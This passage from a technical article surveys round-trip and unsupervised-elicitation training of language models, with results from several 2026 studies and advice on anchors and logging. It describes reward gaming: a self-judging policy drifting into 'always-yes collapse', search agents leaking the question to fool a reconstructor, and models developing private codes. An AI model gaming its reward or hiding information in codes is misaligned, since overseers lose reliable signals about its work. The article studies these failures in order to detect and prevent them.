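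Wen and colleagues then labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. However, the reward model itself did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most reward models were near chance but the one trained on human labels reached 66%, so the model could evidently learn something from labels there that ICM couldn't elicit from it.

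### When another concept is easier to find

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They preferred every poem that contained the word "sun", but asked a Llama model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model could surely detect the word "sun" and apply the rule, but nothing in the task indicated that this was the rule they wanted. Agreement among labels brings out whichever concept is most natural to the model for the question, so the method works only if that concept is the intended one.

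In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem on more realistic data. In place of ICM, they used a related method that takes less compute and has similar accuracy, in which the model labels examples and then labels them again using its first labels as a guide. They also tested CCS and several other probes.

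Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. In another test, which asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

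The makeup of the data also mattered. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on separating safe computer commands from malicious ones, using a training set in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. None of the purely label-free methods scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with the bigger of two models. A few labels from an unrelated, very easy task therefore helped more than a large amount of unlabelled data from the right one. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

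Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under the pretrained model. Choosing answers jointly can give a different result from choosing the most probable answer to each question separately. In their example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. Mustard and "other" are the most probable answers for burgers, at 35% each, while mayonnaise has 30%. But everyone who puts mayonnaise on burgers also puts it on fries, so mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

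Their main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy, which is higher when the pretrained model gives the true answers a higher joint probability. The supervision comes from pretraining, so coherence can't help much if pretraining left the model with the wrong idea. The guarantee also needs some labels and is very loose. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 true answers a probability of 0.9, given the previous ones. Guaranteeing even 50% accuracy with 95% confidence then takes about 2,500 labels, or about 280 if the probability is 0.99. The theory is more useful for explaining the method than for predicting how well a particular run will do.

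An ordinary round trip checks each output only against its own input, whereas in ICM one concept has to fit thousands of examples at once. With a KL weight of 1, round-trip training favours outputs for which $\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)$ is high, which resembles ICM's score for a set containing only the input and its output. An odd reading of one clinic sentence can therefore pass the round trip, even if it would be inconsistent with the model's extractions from a thousand similar sentences.

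A round-trip reward could therefore add a score for how well the model predicts each extraction from its extractions for other sentences. Crouse and colleagues' prior was a simple version of this score. Such a score would catch isolated misreadings but, like that prior, could reinforce a mistake the model makes everywhere.

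## Where do round-trip loops stall, and what keeps them from drifting?

Round-trip training can stall or drift. In a stall, reward and accuracy both level off, and further training only wastes compute. In drift, the reward keeps rising while accuracy stays flat or falls, so the model can get worse with no sign of it in the reward.

### A start that is too weak

In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, one network explains formal certificates and a second rebuilds the certificates from those explanations. The first network needs labelled pairs to begin training. According to the paper, it writes unintelligible text without them, so the second network has nothing to learn from and the cycle collapses.

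Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EchoGen*, measured how good a model has to be before reinforcement learning begins. Their model draws an image from a layout, which is a list of objects with a box for each, and then finds the boxes in its own image. It first learns both tasks from labelled pairs. In a joint stage, it also practises recovering layouts from its own images. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for how closely the recovered boxes match the requested ones. The table gives average precision (AP), which is high when a separate detection program finds the requested objects in the right places.

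| Training stages | AP |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled pairs | 47.26 |
| Labelled pairs, round-trip reward | 48.01 |
| Labelled pairs, joint stage | 52.38 |
| Labelled pairs, joint stage, round-trip reward | 54.61 |

The same reward added 0.75 points to the weaker model and 2.23 to the stronger one. Models that started reinforcement learning with an AP below 40 got much worse. Zou and colleagues explain that such models rarely generate an image good enough to earn an informative reward. When the rewards in a group differ mostly by chance, training still makes some images more likely than others, which can undo what the model learned from labels.

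The threshold of 40 applies only to this model and this measure, but anyone can run a similar test before training. The test involves sampling several outputs for each of a few dozen labelled inputs and checking whether correct outputs lead back to the input more often than wrong ones. If hardly any samples are correct, labelled pairs will probably help more than a round-trip reward.

Translation systems trained without any translated pairs can suffer from a weak start. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why Is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, tested unsupervised methods on ten translation tasks and found that they did badly when the two languages were dissimilar or the two text collections covered different subjects. In every experiment, training with 50,000 translated pairs beat the best unsupervised result. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised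 Machine Translation Work?*, also found losses when the languages used different scripts. These methods probably struggle because they start by matching the two vocabularies, which works only if words appear in similar contexts in both collections.

Large multilingual models have since made the vocabulary matching unnecessary for many languages. Round-trip training of NLLB could start from English text alone because the model had already learned from labeled data, in the form of translated pairs. The old problem remains for languages that this earlier training barely covered, as Liu and colleagues found with Sindhi.

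### Outputs that leave things out

Reconstruction can also stop improving because a good output isn't supposed to preserve every detail of the input. When the certificate networks trained for 50 epochs, the token-by-token reconstruction loss kept falling, but the loss that compares facts levelled off near 0.30 after epoch 10. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* attributes this plateau to facts that ordinary language can't preserve, such as the exact order of a long sequence of states.

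This is doubtful, since an English sentence can list states in order. A more likely cause is that the labelled explanations leave out some facts on purpose, and the first network learned to do the same. Feeding the labelled explanations to the second network would test this. If the loss is also about 0.30, the loop has reached the lowest loss that explanations of this kind allow, and reducing it further would require longer explanations than anyone wanted.

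Without further training, choosing among several ways of generating each explanation raised the share that passed the check from 61.7% to 90.0%. A plateau in training therefore doesn't mean that the model can't produce better outputs. But the same check both selected and scored the explanations, so part of the gain may come from explanations that it passed by mistake.

### Two directions that already agree

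Kong and colleagues stopped swapping roles after four rounds because the gains were shrinking. We would expect the gains to shrink under the Bayes argument, since a return trip gives no new evidence once the two directions agree perfectly.

A small calculation shows how the disagreement disappears. Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and each direction gives the right match the same probability for both of its inputs. Each round trains the forward map and then the inverse. If the KL weight is 1, every phase reaches its optimum, and each phase uses the current model as its reference, then each phase adds the frozen direction's log-odds to those of the direction being trained.

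| Round | Forward right | Inverse right | Input returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Strong inverse* | | | |
| Start | 30% | 80% | 38% |
| 1 | 63% | 87% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 99% | 91% |
| *Weaker inverse* | | | |
| Start | 30% | 60% | 46% |
| 1 | 39% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 37% | 53% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 65% |

With the strong inverse, the first round corrects the forward map because the inverse started out more accurate. After that, both directions favour the right match, and further rounds only make them more confident. The weaker inverse also started out right more often than not, but not by enough to outweigh the forward map's confidence in the wrong match. With the weaker inverse, forward accuracy rises for one round and then falls, but the share of inputs recovered by the round trip rises every round, so that measure alone would wrongly suggest steady improvement.

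Kong and colleagues knew their gains were shrinking because they had validation data. They also used validation error to choose the KL weight and a setting that controls how varied the policy's samples are. A team with no labels would have no validation error to rely on. Kong and colleagues' plot of the reaction tasks over the four rounds is also marked as supervised, so labels may have contributed directly to those gains.

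A loop that has stalled this way needs a new source of disagreement, such as another inverse model or outside information. New inputs are easier to get, and sometimes the model can generate them. Zou and colleagues got an AP of 54.0 with random layouts and 54.5 with layouts written by GPT-4o, compared with 54.6 for layouts from real images.

Kong and colleagues tried something similar with molecules. They removed the descriptions from their dataset and had the model write new ones, which they used as inputs to train the opposite direction, from description to molecule. Both directions improved, but less steadily than with real data. They suspect that the randomness of the sampled descriptions was the cause. Another possible reason is that a description makes claims about a molecule that can be false, whereas a layout is only a request. If the model invents a bacterium in its description,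 the reward is then higher for molecules from which a reader could infer that bacterium.

### A judge that changes with the policy

A frozen inverse keeps the same scoring standard for a whole run, and an inverse trained in alternation with the policy keeps it for one phase at a time. A jointly trained inverse, like the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder, changes throughout training. If the policy and the inverse share parameters, every update to one also changes the other.

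In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested a judge of this last kind with Command R7B, a language model from Cohere. The task was following instructions, with no round trip, but the experiment shows what a shared judge can do. For each prompt, another model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, such as using exactly three bullet points. The policy wrote a response and then judged it against each item. Its reward was the share of items it approved.

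Dash and colleagues evaluated the policy on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The policy's score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. They call this *always-yes collapse*. The model can increase its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of the responses it already writes, and the reward does not favour better writing over more approvals.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
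| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 73.9 |
| The policy itself | 400 | 55.1 |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| The starting model, unchanged | 200 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0 |

Using the starting model as a fixed judge avoided the collapse but brought no improvement. The GPT-OSS models must therefore have produced gains mostly because they are better judges, not just because they are separate from the policy. A frozen inverse has the same limitation, since freezing it adds no knowledge.

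The safeguards consist of four additions to the training:

- The model practises judging on examples whose right verdicts are known.
- It votes several times on each item, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It also practises on its own recent verdicts, but only on items where at least 75% or at most 37.5% of its votes were yes.
- A penalty discourages yes votes on responses that failed at least one item.

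With known verdicts, three votes and a strong penalty, the score was 74.8. A weaker penalty raised it to 75.6, practice on recent verdicts to 76.3, and eight votes to 77.0. If the score is the share of prompts answered correctly, each gain amounts to about four prompts. The runs with safeguards lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would have prevented a collapse by step 400. Of the four safeguards, only the known verdicts bring in outside information. Practice on recent verdicts could reinforce a mistake the judge makes consistently.

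Dash and colleagues also found that judges do better when they check one requirement at a time. GPT-OSS-20B approved 87% of the requirements that a response met and 28% of those it didn't, a ratio of 3.1. When it judged whole responses, it approved 48% of the good ones and 34% of the bad ones, a ratio of 1.4. These ratios play the same role as $r/s$ for a round trip. A round-trip reward might also work better if it checked each recovered fact separately instead of comparing whole sentences.

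A round trip can't collapse quite as this judge did, because no single reconstruction suits every input. When both directions share parameters, the greater danger is that the model develops a private code, which it can decode but others can't read.

### Questions that leak into the output

Some loops drift even with a frozen inverse because the output reveals the input. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in search agents, which are language models that send queries to a search engine, read the results and write an answer. A frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the record of the search and tries to reconstruct the user's question. The reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the original and reconstructed questions.

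Suppose a user asks for the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. If the agent looks up the architect and his birthplace but not the population, the reconstructor would probably guess from the record that the user wanted to know where the architect was born. The agent would therefore get a lower reward than for a complete search.

The agent could avoid this work by pasting the question into its first query. An and colleagues therefore remove the final answer, which often restates the question, and replace the names in the queries with tags. For example, "Burj Khalifa" becomes a tag for a place, and the reconstructor has to find the name in the unaltered search results. They also instruct the reconstructor not to fill gaps from memory and to give no question if the evidence is insufficient.

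The masking is only partial. In a query for the population of a masked place, the word "population" still reveals part of the question, even if the results are useless.

To see whether the masking helps, An and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four versions of the record and averaged its accuracy over seven sets of questions:

| What the reconstructor reads | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Queries, results and final answer | 0.561 |
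| Queries and results | 0.545 |
| Results only | 0.584 |
| Masked queries and results | 0.606 |

Masking the names in the queries raised accuracy by six points. Masked queries also worked better than no queries, probably because they show the reconstructor why the agent ran each search. The evidence for removing the final answer is weaker, since accuracy fell slightly when An and colleagues removed it and left the queries unmasked. They didn't test masking the queries while keeping the final answer.

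The round trip was also compared with Search-R1, which rewards the agent for giving the correct answer, and with a language model that judges the search and the answer by written criteria.

| Agent | Correct answers | Round trip | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.649 | 0.636 | 0.579 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.649 | 0.662 | 0.624 |

The round trip did about as well as training on correct answers. Its lead with the first agent is smaller than it looks, because it comes entirely from five more correct answers on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions. The scoring may have favoured the round trip, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also marked the test answers and accepts different wordings, whereas the Search-R1 reward required an exact match.

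The round trip's advantage over the judge is less certain for the largest agent. The agent trained with the judge scored higher on four of the seven sets and tied on another. The round trip has the higher average because the judge-trained agent scored only 0.556 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.896 for the round trip. An untrained version of the same agent, prompted to search, scored 0.881 on TriviaQA, so something may have gone wrong in the judge-trained agent's test.

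These results show that a search agent can improve without being given correct answers if a capable outside model reads its records, but they don't show that it could improve equally well with a copy of itself as the reconstructor.

### Which anchors hold?

An anchor is anything that ties the loop to a standard that the policy can't change. The available anchors stop different kinds of failure:

| Anchor | What it prevents | What gets past it |
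| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled pairs in training | Codes and swapped meanings that the labels contradict | Mistakes on matters the labels don't cover |
| Compiler or parser | Malformed outputs | Well-formed outputs that are wrong |
| Renderer as the return leg | Codes and gaps filled from memory | Wrong outputs that look the same when rendered |
| Frozen inverse | Codes that need a cooperating inverse | Shared errors, copying |
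| Separate inverse model | Tricks that work on only one model | Mistakes common to both models, copying |
| KL penalty | Sudden or extreme changes | Slow drift, mistakes the model already favoured |
| Stopping on a labelled test set | Training past the peak | Drift too small for the test set to show |

A renderer is the most attractive of these, because a program that draws a chart from a specification can't learn a code or remember facts about famous people. *CycleChart* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train a model that writes chart specifications from tables and requests. The renderer draws each chart and records the exact numbers it plotted, so nobody has to label the picture. The model then learns to recover the specification and the numbers from the picture.

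The method does use labels, though, since the model learns to write specifications from correct examples. To save time, Deng and colleagues rendered the charts from those examples in advance, so the model practised reading charts drawn from correct specifications rather than its own. This makes drift unlikely, but it also means the return leg never tests the model's own mistakes.

The baseline was ordinary training on the same tasks and data, except that the tasks in each example didn't share a chart. Sharing a chart raised accuracy on chart questions from 72.1% to 75.5% and improved the other three scores by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Each result comes from a single run.

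A renderer would do more to prevent drift in a loop that starts from the picture. The model would write a specification for an existing chart, the renderer would draw a new chart from that specification, and a program would compare the two pictures. This needs no labels, and a wrong specification could pass only if it produced nearly the same picture. The same design could work for web pages or mathematical formulas, but no renderer can turn triples back into a sentence.

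Labelled pairs are useful even where a renderer isn't available. Zou and colleagues note that their model could turn a layout into meaningless image tokens that decode back into the same layout. During the joint stage, they prevent this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{loop}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}$ measures errors against real images, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{loop}}$ measures failures to recover the layout, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If each layout had exactly one right image, and each image one layout, a model that got both directions exactly right would bring both terms to their minimum. A model with a code would bring only the second there. In reality many images fit one layout, so the two terms can conflict somewhat.

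A separate inverse model is worth having mainly when it has information the policy lacks. In the experiments on search and instruction following, the outside models were probably much more capable than most of the policies they helped train, so some of the apparent benefit of independence may just come from using a stronger model to train a weaker one.

The KL penalty takes little compute but is the least informative, because it limits how far the policy moves in any direction, right or wrong. In the small calculation above, each phase used the current model as its reference, so the policy could keep moving towards the wrong match every round despite the penalty.

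Early stopping needs labels only for testing. Deng and colleagues found that most scores levelled off within 400 to 800 of their 2,000 steps, and they recommend stopping there to keep the model from overfitting to one chart format. The labelled test set can be small if the aim is to catch a collapse. With 200 inputs and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 19-point fall like the one Dash and colleagues saw. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,400 inputs.

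A team with only a few hundred labels should probably set them aside for testing before using any for training, because a labelled test set can reveal drift from any cause, while each of the other anchors guards only against particular causes.

### What to log during training

Most of these measurements need only the occasional extra run of the inverse map on a fixed sample of inputs:

- **Reward and labelled accuracy.** If both level off, the loop has stalled. If the reward rises while accuracy falls, as in majority-vote training, the loop is drifting, and the best version of the model is an earlier one.
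- **The spread of rewards within each group, before GRPO rescales it.** A spread near zero means there is little left to learn from. If accuracy is high, training has done its job. If it is low, either every sample fails or they all share an error that the inverse map undoes.
- **How often right and wrong outputs return the input, on the labelled set.** These are $r$ and $s$. Once they are close together, the reward no longer favours right outputs, even if it is still rising.
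- **The reward from a second inverse model that plays no part in training.** If the training reward rises and this one doesn't, the policy is probably adapting to quirks of the first inverse.
- **The reward after a harmless change to the output,** such as a paraphrase or a new order. A growing drop suggests that the wording or order has become a code.
- **The reward with the output missing or swapped for another input's.** If it stays high, the inverse is getting the original from memory or from its prompt.
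- **Overlap between output and input.** A steady rise suggests copying, unless the task naturally leaves much of the input unchanged.
- **Length, repetition and variety of outputs.** Shrinking outputs, or the same output for different inputs, are signs of collapse. Repetition can grow while the reward improves, as it did over rounds of preference training on activations.
- **Distance from the original model.** A sudden jump in the KL divergence often means that the policy has found a shortcut, so it is a good moment to read some outputs.
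- **Approval of known failures, if a model judges its own work.** A rising rate is an early sign of always-yes collapse.
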